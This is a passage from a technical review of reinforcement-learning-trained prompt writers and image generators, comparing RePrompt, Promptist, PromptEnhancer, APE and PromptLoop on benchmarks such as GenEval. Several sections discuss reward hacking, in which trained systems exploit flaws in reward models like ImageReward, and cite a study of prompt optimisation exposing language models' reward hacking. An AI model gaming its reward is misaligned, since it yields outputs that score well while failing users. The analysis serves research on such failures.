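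The GenEval evaluation is more convincing because its detector was not part of the reward, so the language model had no direct way to learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### Training data and GenEval scores

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 list 288 everyday objects and put them into six templates adapted from GenEval. This gave 9,000 prompts, which they filtered to avoid overlap with GenEval. They used 8,000 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate example outputs, and the other 1,000 for reinforcement learning.

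The table shows GenEval scores for FLUX.1-dev with different prompt writers.

| Prompt writer | Overall | Position | Counting | Colours | Two objects | Two coloured objects | One object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
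| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| RePrompt | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The overall score rose from 0.66 to 0.76, and about 70% of the gain came from position. A small trained model also did better than GPT-5, which wrote its prompts without feedback from FLUX images.

RePrompt raised FLUX's counting score only slightly, from 0.75 with the user's own words to 0.77. Every untrained language model in the comparison lowered the score, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, lowered it to 0.56. Wu and colleagues report a 22% improvement for RePrompt, but they measure it from the untrained Qwen model's 0.63, so most of the gain recovers what Qwen's rewriting had lost.

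The same prompt-writing model also improved scores for image generators not used in its training. Stable Diffusion 3 went from 0.69 to 0.75, and PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, went from 0.54 to 0.62. On Stable Diffusion 3, the position score rose from 0.22 to 0.59 while counting and colours each fell by 0.02, so position accounted for the entire gain. Describing a plausible layout in words seems to help several generators, though the model may also have learned things specific to FLUX.

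The language model that writes the prompts adds about ten seconds to the 20 seconds FLUX needs to generate an image on one A100. Idea2Img, which generates images and revises its prompt over several rounds, took 140 seconds. It scored 0.69 on a subset of GenEval, compared with 0.76 for RePrompt.

### Which parts of the training matter

Wu and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the writer. All of these results are for FLUX.1-dev on GenEval.

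| Version of the writer | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Supervised tuning only | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning only, without a reasoning trace | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a reasoning trace | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning with a trace | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

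Supervised tuning alone raised the position score by 0.08 and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 0.06, but the two together raised it by 0.27. GRPO can reinforce a good layout only if the prompt-writing model sometimes produces one. Supervised tuning may have made good layouts common enough for GRPO to reinforce them using the image scores.

Without the reasoning trace, the overall score after reinforcement learning was the same as before any training. The trace was therefore important in this setup, but allowing a longer one did not help. The full system scored 0.76 with reasoning limited to 512 tokens, 0.74 with 1,024, and 0.73 with 2,048, as the position score dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

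The choice of image judge made less difference. The full training reached 0.74 with either ImageReward or GPT-4V as the only judge, and 0.75 with the two weighted 0.7 and 0.3 in either direction. GenEval scores about 2,200 images per test, so the standard error of an overall score is close to 0.01 even if every image is treated as independent. Wu and colleagues report a single figure for each setting. The gap of 0.02 between one judge and two could easily be chance, though the gap on position was wider, at 0.62 with both judges and 0.52 or 0.53 with either alone.

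Wu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4V with open vision-language models. The system scored 0.74 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.73 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They take this as evidence that the method does not need a proprietary judge. But ImageReward had already reached 0.74 without a second judge, so adding the open models brought no measurable improvement.

Surprisingly, ImageReward alone raised position to 0.52, even though it scored below chance on Winoground. This may be because Winoground varies the caption as well as the image, whereas GRPO keeps the prompt fixed and compares only images. ImageReward is therefore useful in GRPO if it gives somewhat higher scores, on average, to pictures that show both objects clearly in a sensible arrangement. It may also have helped that supervised tuning had already taught the writer something about layouts. Neither explanation has direct experimental support,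 but both are consistent with the results.

Wu and colleagues report that the reward fluctuated when they trained on a single judge and rose steadily when they used both judges. They treat the steady rise as a sign of a reliable training signal. The curve is weak evidence by itself, because a proxy reward also rises during over-optimisation. The GenEval results are better evidence, but they cover only the end of training.

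Lee and Ye (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment*, ran a similar experiment with less success. They trained a prompt-writing model with a RePrompt-style reward and Wu and colleagues' prompts. Their image generator was SDXL-turbo, which needs only a few denoising steps.

| Prompt writer for SDXL-turbo | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.545 |
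| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 0.642 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on the RePrompt-style reward | 0.788 | 0.510 |

Training raised the ImageReward score, which was part of the reward, but slightly lowered the score on GenEval, a benchmark outside the reward. After training, the images scored lower on GenEval than images from the users' own prompts. Lee and Ye ran this partial replication, which omitted the reasoning trace, as a baseline for their own method. Its outcome is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning without a trace brought no overall gain on GenEval. Together, the two experiments suggest that the image reward alone does not improve composition, and that the result depends heavily on what the language model does before it writes the prompt.

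### Results beyond the training templates

The training prompts differ from the GenEval prompts but have the same form. A language model trained on thousands of requests like "a photo of a dog above a cow" may have become good at GenEval-style requests specifically.

To test this, Wu and colleagues retrained the system on user requests that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated from 100,000 varied real-world images. This produced 100,000 examples for supervised tuning and 10,000 for reinforcement learning. With the retrained writer, FLUX scored 0.75 on GenEval, 0.01 below its score with the original writer, and its position score was 0.58. Most of the gain therefore does not require training on GenEval's templates.

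The comparison does not isolate the effect of the templates, because the new dataset was also more than ten times as large. A better test would use equal amounts of both kinds of data. Templates may be an efficient way to teach composition, since training on 9,000 template prompts worked about as well as training on 110,000 varied examples.

Results on other benchmarks also point to a real but uneven improvement. T2I-CompBench has more complex prompts about objects, their attributes and their relations. RePrompt raised FLUX's spatial score on it from 0.249 to 0.330 and its numeracy score from 0.610 to 0.650, but left texture unchanged at 0.652. It slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 3's colour and texture scores. On the long, detailed prompts in TIIF-Bench, FLUX's overall score rose from 71.8 to 77.8.

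Wu and colleagues also had 15 people rate 30 randomly chosen examples on scales from 1 to 5. The figures below are for FLUX.

| Prompt writer | Match between text and image | Image quality | Readability of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 4.45 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 3.95 | 4.48 | 4.25 |
| RePrompt | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The gain in how well the images match the text is large and agrees with the automatic results. The gain in image quality over the untrained model is only 0.07, which a sample of 30 examples probably cannot distinguish from zero. Wu and colleagues report averages without confidence intervals or a measure of how much the raters agreed. A language model trained to raise a score could drift into prompts that work on the image generator but make no sense to a person, and the readability ratings show no sign of this.

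In a separate evaluation, people rated the reasoning traces from 0 to 10. RePrompt got 9.7 for correctness and GPT-5 got 9.9. Wu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come from stuffing the prompt with keywords. The ratings show that the traces are sensible, but not that they improved the images. The comparison between training with and without a trace is more relevant to that question.

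### Details nobody asked for

For the request "A photo of a bus above a boat", RePrompt produced a prompt about a modern bus floating magically over a luxury yacht. The water reflects the bizarre scene, the edges of the bus blur like a mirage, and the passengers carry on as though nothing unusual were happening. The user asked for none of these details. A photo of a bus crossing a bridge over a boat would also have satisfied the request, and more people would have expected it.

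Wu and colleagues call this failure hallucination through over-reasoning. The writer produces an overly long trace and turns its own guesses into requirements. They suggest that long traces may also dilute the user's instructions, which could explain why GenEval scores are lower when the reasoning limit is larger. In another failure they describe, the writer's prompt is correct but the generator can't draw it, for example when several objects overlap heavily.

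The reward only weakly discourages unwanted additions. ImageReward and GPT-4V score the picture against the user's original words, so a misplaced object may lower the score. But a yacht in place of a plain boat still matches "boat", and an attractive surreal scene may score higher for its looks. GenEval would not detect the problem either, because the passengers and the mirage don't affect its checks on the bus and the boat.

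The length limit should have discouraged this prompt, which at 97 words is well over 77 tokens and would have received −1 for length during training. A penalty on average reward makes long prompts less likely but does not rule them out.

It is also hard to say which additions are failures. Wu and colleagues present their expansion of "A photo of a cat working in an office" as a success. It adds glasses and a small tie to the cat, and a coffee cup, scattered papers and a city view to the office. The glasses may please some users and annoy others, and the human study did not ask raters whether the images contained unwanted details. A developer who wanted a more literal writer could instruct the vision-language judge to mark down anything the prompt doesn't mention, at the risk of empty backgrounds.

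### What "without human-annotated data" means

The abstract says RePrompt was trained end to end "without human-annotated data". This is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody ranked RePrompt's prompts or the resulting images during reinforcement learning, but human judgement influenced the system in three other ways.

Human preferences enter RePrompt's training most directly through ImageReward, which is half of the visual reward. ImageReward learned from comparisons collected by Xu and colleagues, whose annotators labelled the prompts as well as the images. RePrompt's training reuses all this annotation work, so it doesn't have to be repeated.

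Human ratings also influence RePrompt through GPT-4V, which OpenAI fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training shaped GPT-4V's answers, including its ratings of images, even though the human ratings were not about RePrompt's task. Their influence cannot be separated from everything else GPT-4V learned.

The third route is supervised tuning. Each of the 8,000 examples needs a reasoning trace and an expanded prompt for the writer to imitate. Wu and colleagues explain where the user prompts came from, but not who or what wrote these targets. They mention a "distillation policy" as a possible reference model for the KL penalty. Distillation means training on another model's outputs, so a larger language model may have written the targets. If so, people had no direct part in writing them, but that model's own training probably included human feedback. Wu and colleagues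 also list the need for fine-tuning with "compositional supervision" as a limitation. *PromptEnhancer* (2026) built 485,119 supervised examples for a similar writer, in a process that included human selection.

The reduced versions of RePrompt give some idea of how much each route contributed.

| Version | Human judgement removed | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | None | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V as the only judge | ImageReward's human comparisons | 0.74 |
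| ImageReward as the only judge | Human feedback in GPT-4V's training | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning without supervised tuning | Any human input to the targets | 0.72 |

No single route is essential, since each version still scores well above the untrained writer's 0.68. But every version keeps at least one route, and it's hard to see how one could drop them all, because removing both judges would leave no score for the image. Even before this training, the Qwen model had learned from text that people wrote.

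Other researchers make a narrower and more defensible claim about the same kind of training. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which also trains a prompt writer on ratings from multimodal language models, claims only to avoid the cost of collecting supervised examples. NVIDIA's *APE*, a prompt writer from 2026, gets its rewards from images rather than reference rewrites. RePrompt can similarly be described as needing no new human labels for writing prompts.

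The difference affects how far one can trust the reward. ImageReward dates from 2023 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024, so ImageReward's annotators never saw a FLUX image. Training used their choices among other generators' images to judge FLUX images, and no person checked the scores as the writer's prompts changed. Wu and colleagues warn that a bias in the reward may pass into the prompts. New human labels during training could have helped reveal such a bias. Without them, the main human check on the finished images is the 15 raters who looked at 30 examples.

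### Whether reasoning makes the reward less variable

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the reasoning trace. They state a theorem that writing a trace first reduces the variance of the reward, and conclude that training needs fewer samples and becomes more stable. The proof uses the law of total variance. For a reward *r* and a trace *H*, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_H\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid H)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid H]\big)$$

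The first term is the variance within traces, which is how much the reward varies among prompts that follow from the same notes. The second term is the variance between traces, which is large when some notes lead to much better pictures than others. In the theorem, the variance within traces stands for the variance of a writer that reasons, and the sum of the two terms stands for the variance of a writer that does not. Since the variance between traces cannot be negative, the variance within traces cannot exceed the sum.

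The law of total variance is correct, but the theorem applies it to a situation that does not occur in RePrompt's training. Counting only the variance within traces makes sense if the language model samples several prompts from one fixed trace. In RePrompt, each of the four outputs in a group has its own trace, so the variance of their rewards includes both the variance within traces and the variance between them, and the claimed reduction does not occur.

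An invented example shows the size of the discrepancy. Suppose the writer produces one of two traces for the couch prompt, each half the time. The trace that plans a shelf leads to a reward of 0.8 or 1.0, and the trace that plans only soft lighting leads to 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability in each case. The variance within each trace is 0.01. The average rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, so the variance between traces is 0.09, and the total variance is 0.10.

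Wu and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to turn variance into a number of samples. To estimate the mean reward to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

$$N \geq \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

samples. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the variance within traces gives 10 samples. The total variance, which applies when every output has a new trace, gives 100. Drawing ten prompts from a single trace would not solve the problem, because the average would come out near 0.9 or near 0.3, while the writer's true mean reward is 0.6.

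Sharing one trace across the group would also teach the writer little about which plans are better. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all four outputs began with the same notes, the updates to those notes would largely cancel. The writer learns to plan a shelf from the variance between traces, which the theorem leaves out.

Reasoning might still reduce the variance in practice, since a writer that plans first may produce more consistent prompts. But the law of total variance only divides up the variance of a single writer, so it cannot show that a writer that plans has lower variance than one that does not. That would require measuring the spread of rewards for a writer trained with reasoning traces and for one trained without them, which Wu and colleagues do not report. Their best evidence for reasoning is the experiment in which it raised the GenEval score from 0.68 to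 0.72, a result that does not depend on the theorem.

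## Other systems trained on the same scores: prompt writers and image generators

Promptist, a prompt writer that Microsoft researchers built in 2022, preceded RePrompt. Other researchers have since trained prompt writers on different judges, or trained the image generator's weights instead. Training the weights affects reward hacking because it changes which images the system can learn to produce.

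### Promptist

In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) started with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected 90,000 prompts that experienced users had published on the website Lexica. Most name a subject and then list style terms, as in "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". The researchers cut or rephrased each prompt to resemble an ordinary request, producing 360,000 pairs, and trained GPT-2 to turn the ordinary version back into the expert one.

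They then trained the model with PPO on this reward:

$$R = f_{\mathrm{aes}} + f_{\mathrm{rel}} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

The aesthetic term is the aesthetic predictor's score for images from the new prompt, minus its score for images from the user's own words. The relevance term uses the CLIP cosine between the new image and the user's own words:

$$f_{\mathrm{rel}} = \min(20 \cos - 5.6,\ 0)$$

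The last part is a KL penalty, with η set to 0.2, that keeps the prompt writer close to the supervised-tuned model. Stable Diffusion generated three images per prompt, and averaging their scores reduced the noise in the reward.

The relevance term reaches its maximum of zero at a cosine of 0.28, so a closer match adds nothing to the reward. Below 0.28, each 0.01 drop in cosine lowers the term by 0.2 points. A rewrite that lowers the cosine from 0.28 to 0.26 but raises the aesthetic score by 0.5 thus increases the reward by 0.1. The table gives results on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests.

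| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP cosine |
|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Written by an experienced user | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 after supervised tuning | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Supervised tuning accounts for 0.68 of the 0.79-point gain in the aesthetic score. Reinforcement learning mattered more on plain photo captions, which look less like Lexica prompts. Rewards on those captions improved by an average of 0.28 after supervised tuning and 0.48 after reinforcement learning. Three annotators generally preferred images made from Promptist's prompts to those made from the users' own words.

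The lower cosine is harder to interpret. Some of the drop may occur because the images depart from the request, but Ba and colleagues found that CLIP scores can also fall because an image contains more detail.

Promptist changes the style of a picture more readily than its layout. For "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", it added "digital Art", the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski and a reference to the art website ArtStation. Hao and colleagues report that the Lexica prompts bias the system towards artwork rather than realistic photographs, because most of those prompts name an artist. They also saw that very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading images, especially for short requests, so during training they picked the maximum length at random between 15 and 75 tokens.

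### PromptEnhancer and its 24 key points

A CLIP cosine doesn't show what is wrong with an image. For *PromptEnhancer*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built a judge called AlignEvaluator around 24 things that image generators get wrong. These include negation (a request for beef noodles without scallions), pronoun reference ("The large ball broke the table because it was made of metal"), counting, hand movements, facial expressions and the placement of written text.

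The team trained AlignEvaluator on images with a score for each key point. But during reinforcement learning, AlignEvaluator returns a single number for each image, so the reward doesn't indicate which key point caused a low score. The key-point scores can help the prompt writer only by making that number more accurate.

The prompt writer is a seven-billion-parameter language model. It first learned from the 485,119 examples described earlier, whose reasoning and rewrites came from larger language models. GRPO then trained it on about 50,000 further prompts, with eight rewrites per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001, one fortieth of RePrompt's. The image generator, HunyuanImage 2.1, stayed frozen.

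Accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. It improved on 20 key points, stayed the same on two and fell by less than one percentage point on two. The largest gains were 17.3 points for resemblance, such as a lake shaped like a guitar, 17.2 for impossible scenes and 15.0 for counting. RePrompt had raised FLUX's counting score by only 0.02, though with a different generator and test.

*PromptEnhancer* compares HunyuanImage with and without the finished writer, so it does not separate the effect of the judge from that of the supervised examples. The team also organised the test around the same 24 points as the judge, so a gain there is less independent than RePrompt's gain on GenEval, which was measured by a detector that had no part in training. *PromptEnhancer* describes the writer as suitable for any image generator, but all its experiments use HunyuanImage 2.1.

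### A model that judges its own images

One vision-language model can write the prompts and also grade the results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried this with VILA-1.5, an open model with eight billion parameters. Training worked as follows:

1. The model writes eight versions of a user's prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws an image from each.
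2. The same model rates every image for beauty, likely human preference and match to the original prompt. It does this three times and averages the results.
3. The versions with the highest and lowest totals form a pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the winning version more likely and the losing one less likely. DPO trains on such pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

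The model also rated its own written evaluations, and the best and worst formed further training pairs. The two rounds used 10,000 and then 20,000 prompts.

| Stage | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 20.74 | 5.50 | 0.27 |
| After supervised tuning | 20.79 | 5.95 | 0.25 |
| After the first round | 20.81 | 6.31 | 0.24 |
| After the second round | 20.86 | 6.59 | 0.24 |

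The aesthetic score rose by more than a point, but PickScore barely moved. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a PickScore gap of 0.12 means a 53% chance that a person prefers the new image. In a study with 20 volunteers, the final model won about 55% of comparisons with the supervised version. The CLIP cosine fell even though the model was rating how well each image matched its prompt. Without that rating, the cosine fell further, to 0.22.

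Yang and colleagues say that the judge improves along with the writer. Its accuracy on human choices from Pick-a-Pic was 48.0% before training, 66.1% after supervised tuning and 66.4% after the first round of DPO. Nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised stage, which used examples filtered to agree with existing preference data. The system needed fewer new labels than earlier ones, but it still relied on human choices to train its judge.

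A version with a fixed judge reached an aesthetic score of only 6.26, which is some evidence for updating the judge. But the aesthetic predictor is a weak test of this, since it scores images without using the prompt. This design also carries a particular danger. If the model becomes biased toward some style of image, it can both produce that style and rate it highly, with no outside score to correct it.

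### APE and the problem of adding rewards

NVIDIA's APE comes in two versions. In the simpler one, a small language model rewrites the prompt in a single pass and learns through GRPO. The researchers first trained it on one score at a time, using Z-Image-turbo as the image generator. Images made from the original prompts scored 0.300 on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. Rewriting the prompts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 0.280 before training and raised it to 0.323 after training.

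They then trained on PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 together and checked the results on scores outside the reward. ImageReward was 1.06 with the users' original prompts and 1.19 with the trained 0.6-billion-parameter writer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter writer it was 1.04, slightly worse than with the original prompts. The larger writer had also improved less on the scores in its reward.

When scores are added together, one can dominate the others. Suppose four images get preference scores from 21 to 24 and CLIP cosines from 0.26 to 0.32. If GRPO is applied to the plain sum, the cosine has almost no effect. The more complex version of APE uses GDPO, which converts each reward into a separate advantage within the group, then adds the advantages.

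| Image | Preference score | CLIP cosine | Advantage from the plain sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.28 | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.32 | −0.42 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.26 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

Image 4 looks best but matches its prompt worst. The plain sum reinforces it most strongly, while GDPO neither reinforces nor discourages it and instead reinforces images 2 and 3. (GDPO also rescales the totals across the whole batch, which the table omits.) With GDPO, however, GRPO's weakness with nearly equal scores affects each reward separately, so noise in the cosines can count as much as a real difference in preference.

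The complex version splits the rewriting into several steps. A router chooses which aspects of the prompt need work, such as lighting or composition. Separate rewriters fill those in, and a composer combines the results into one prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 10,000 supervised examples and scoring rubrics. The table shows results with a four-billion-parameter language model and Z-Image-turbo on the short prompts of UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow complex requests.

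| Prompt writer | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Untrained model, one pass | 0.722 |
| Untrained model, split into steps | 0.772 |
| Split into steps, after supervised tuning | 0.823 |
| Split into steps, after supervised tuning and GDPO | 0.836 |

Reinforcement learning contributed 0.012 of the total gain of 0.143, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system, as with Promptist. The reinforcement learning ran for only 30 steps, and longer training might have added more. When the same untrained model rewrote prompts for another generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, that generator's score fell from 0.806 to 0.478. With the trained version, the score was 0.846.

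All these prompt writers learn from rewards their developers chose in advance. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that prompt methods designed around particular rewards work less well with others. Their method searches for a good prompt when the user makes a request, so the reward can change without retraining.

### Training the generator through its denoising steps

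A developer can also leave the prompt alone and change the image generator. Black and colleagues' DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision, is one such method. At every step the generator predicts a slightly cleaner image and adds a little random noise to it. Write $x_t$ for the image with *t* steps left and $x_0$ for the finished picture. The gradient that DDPO follows is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

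where *c* is the prompt and *r* is the reward, usually measured against an average.

Suppose that at one step the generator predicts 0.50 for one number in the image, and the random noise changes it to 0.53. The update moves the prediction towards 0.53 if the finished picture scores above average, and away from it if the picture scores below average. Over many images, the updates from noise that had no effect on the score cancel out, and the changes that raised the score remain.

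DDPO needs only the final score, so it works with any judge. But every step gets the same reward, even if one early step determined where the vase would go. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes the result as unstable learning with highly variable gradients.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, apply GRPO to this kind of training. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and each image's advantage applies to all the steps that produced it. Newer generators such as FLUX normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, which leaves no random choices to reinforce. Flow-GRPO adds noise along the path so the generator can try alternatives. It also uses a KL penalty to limit how much training changes the generator, as *GARDO* (2025) notes.

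### Passing gradients through the judge

ImageReward and HPSv2 are neural networks, so a developer with access to their weights can calculate how the score would respond to a change in any pixel. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, and the later method DRaFT use this information directly. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)$$

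The last factor shows how each pixel should change to raise the score, and the other factor converts those into changes to the generator's weights. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so the judge supplies that many numbers per image, compared with one under DDPO.

Tracing the gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory. ReFL avoids this by stopping partway through, estimating the finished picture from the partly denoised one, and applying the reward to that estimate. DRaFT traces the gradient back through the sampling process, though its variants that need less computation do this only for the final part.

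These methods do not work with every judge. GenEval's pass-or-fail result has no useful gradient, because moving the vase by one pixel almost never changes that result. Developers who can use GPT-4V only through OpenAI's service cannot calculate its gradients either.

Detailed gradients also make it easier to exploit the reward model. Small changes spread over thousands of pixels can alter a neural network's output without making the picture look better to a person, and the gradient points directly to such changes. In one example in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), training with a DRaFT variant raised the HPSv2.1 score while other scores and the visible quality of the images fell. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes the problem partly to applying one reward to consecutive denoising steps, as though every step did the same job.

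### Training the writer and the generator together

Some newer systems train both prompt writing and image generation. In T2I-R1 (2025), one model first plans the picture in words and then produces the image as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both tasks. PromptRL (2026) trains a separate language model and image generator in one loop. The language model's varied prompts give the generator more kinds of images to learn from, and the language model can still be used to improve prompts after training.

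A combined system could learn to plan a shelf for the vase and to draw one better. But because training changes the part that draws, it lacks the protection of a frozen generator.

### What a frozen generator rules out

That protection has a simple mathematical form. Let *A* be some set of bad images, for example pictures covered in coloured noise that a reward model happens to like. Let $G(A|c)$ be the chance that the frozen generator draws such an image from prompt *c*, and let $\pi(c|q)$ be the chance that the writer turns request *q* into that prompt. The overall chance of a bad image is

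$$P(A|q) = \sum_c \pi(c|q)\, G(A|c) \;\leq\; \max_c G(A|c)$$

If no prompt makes the generator draw such a picture more than 1% of the time, no prompt writer can push the rate above 1%, however long it trains and even without a KL penalty. When the generator's own weights change, *G* changes too, so the limit no longer applies.

The limit depends on the worst image that any prompt can get from the generator, and nobody can check every prompt. *GARDO* names extreme saturation and visual noise as two things that trained generators produce to score well with a flawed judge. A prompt writer would probably struggle to get a frozen generator to draw the exact noise that a judge scores highly. Extreme saturation would be much easier, because the writer can ask for vivid neon colours.

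The limit also doesn't prevent good pictures of the wrong thing. FLUX could easily draw RePrompt's magical yacht, and it can just as easily draw the digital art that Promptist gives a user who wanted a photograph. A prompt writer can exploit a judge's bias toward attractive images by changing the subject or the style. A generator with trainable weights can do the same, and can also learn textures and patterns that it would never have drawn before training.

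The same restriction applies to improvements. If FLUX cannot draw two heavily overlapping objects correctly from any prompt, training a prompt writer will not help, whereas training FLUX might.

Prompts are also easier to inspect. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimised language models' prompts on tasks with exploitable rewards. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

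Their method differs from the training described here because it changes one set of instructions, not the model's weights. What Promptist learned is stored in its weights, and it writes a new prompt for each request. A developer can still read those prompts, notice that the same artist keeps appearing, and filter out the name. Developers can't read a change in an image generator's weights in the same way.

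### Lee and Ye's comparison

Lee and Ye suggest that prompts may act as a buffer against reward hacking, because training leaves the generator unchanged. To compare prompt training with weight training, they built *PromptLoop*, which rewrites the prompt while the image is forming. A vision-language model with three billion parameters revises the prompt using an estimate of the finished image, and the frozen generator continues from the new prompt. They trained this model with GRPO, using the final image's score. During testing, it revised each prompt five times.

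Changing the prompt partway through gives the writer more control than a fixed prompt does, and probably more ways to exploit a judge. Early prompts tended to set a general look, with terms such as "photorealistic" and "vivid colors", while middle prompts added concrete objects and lighting.

Lee and Ye trained every method in the table on ImageReward alone. They took results for DDPO and ReFL from points in training where the reward was close to PromptLoop's. This is a sensible design because it compares what each method loses in reaching a similar proxy reward. The single-prompt writer is their version of RePrompt without a reasoning trace. The last column is a vision-language model's rating, which gives equal weight to the match to the prompt and the look of the image.

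| Generator and method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untrained | 0.724 | 0.2805 | 6.07 | 0.735 |
| SDXL with ReFL | 1.012 | 0.2740 | 6.29 | 0.715 |
| SDXL with a single-prompt writer | 1.015 | 0.2796 | 6.52 | 0.763 |
| SDXL with PromptLoop | 1.095 | 0.2807 | 6.58 | 0.764 |
| SD 1.5, untrained | 0.082 | 0.2678 | 5.46 | 0.675 |
| SD 1.5 with DDPO | 0.605 | 0.2726 | 5.56 | 0.693 |
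| SD 1.5 with ReFL | 0.625 | 0.2748 | 5.58 | 0.691 |
| SD 1.5 with a single-prompt writer | 0.434 | 0.2684 | 5.85 | 0.722 |
| SD 1.5 with PromptLoop | 0.632 | 0.2701 | 5.85 | 0.725 |

The results for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, fit the idea of a buffer. ReFL raised ImageReward but lowered HPSv2 and the vision-language model's rating below their values for the untrained generator. PromptLoop scored higher on ImageReward without lowering any of the other scores.

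On Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, DDPO and ReFL raised all four scores, and both improved HPSv2 more than PromptLoop did at a similar ImageReward. Neither method's scores look like reward hacking. ReFL, which passes gradients through the reward model, did slightly better than DDPO on HPSv2, so these figures do not show that passing gradients this way did more harm at this level of reward.

PromptLoop leads on the last two columns for both generators, but neither column is a strong test of robustness. Prompt rewriting raises the aesthetic score even if the writer has learned nothing useful. When the untrained vision-language model rewrote SDXL's prompts, the aesthetic score rose to 6.28 although ImageReward fell to 0.511. The ratings came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model PromptLoop's writer started from, so the two may share preferences.

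Lee and Ye rely partly on example pictures to argue that ReFL raised ImageReward scores in ways that look like reward hacking to a person, and that the usual metrics did not clearly show the damage. They may be right, since those metrics can miss the same flaws that ImageReward misses. But they chose the examples themselves and collected no human ratings, so readers cannot tell how common the problem was.

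In Lee and Ye's experiment with the RePrompt-style reward on SDXL-turbo, PromptLoop raised ImageReward from 0.777 to 0.852. GenEval rose only from 0.545 to 0.548, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The single-prompt writer lowered GenEval to 0.510 with the same frozen generator, so freezing the generator does not by itself prevent a decline in that score.

The comparisons with weight training support the buffer idea for only one of the two generators. They also test each method at only one level of reward. Over-optimisation appears as training continues, so a stronger test would train all the methods well past that level and ask people to compare the images at several stages. If the frozen generator acts as a buffer, human ratings should fall later, or less, for the prompt writers.

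The comparison does give developers a practical reason to consider prompt training: a trained prompt writer can be reused with other generators. The PromptLoop writer trained with Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised SDXL's ImageReward to 1.086, almost as high as the writer trained with SDXL itself. It also raised the score of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model whose weights had already been trained with DDPO, from 0.605 to 0.984. Flaws in the prompts could transfer just as easily, since the same writer would be used with every generator.

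## Why a rising score stops meaning a better output

A developer can use a reward model without training the generator. In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces *n* outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This exploits the reward model's errors for the same reason that reinforcement learning does, but the math is simpler.

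### Selection favours error

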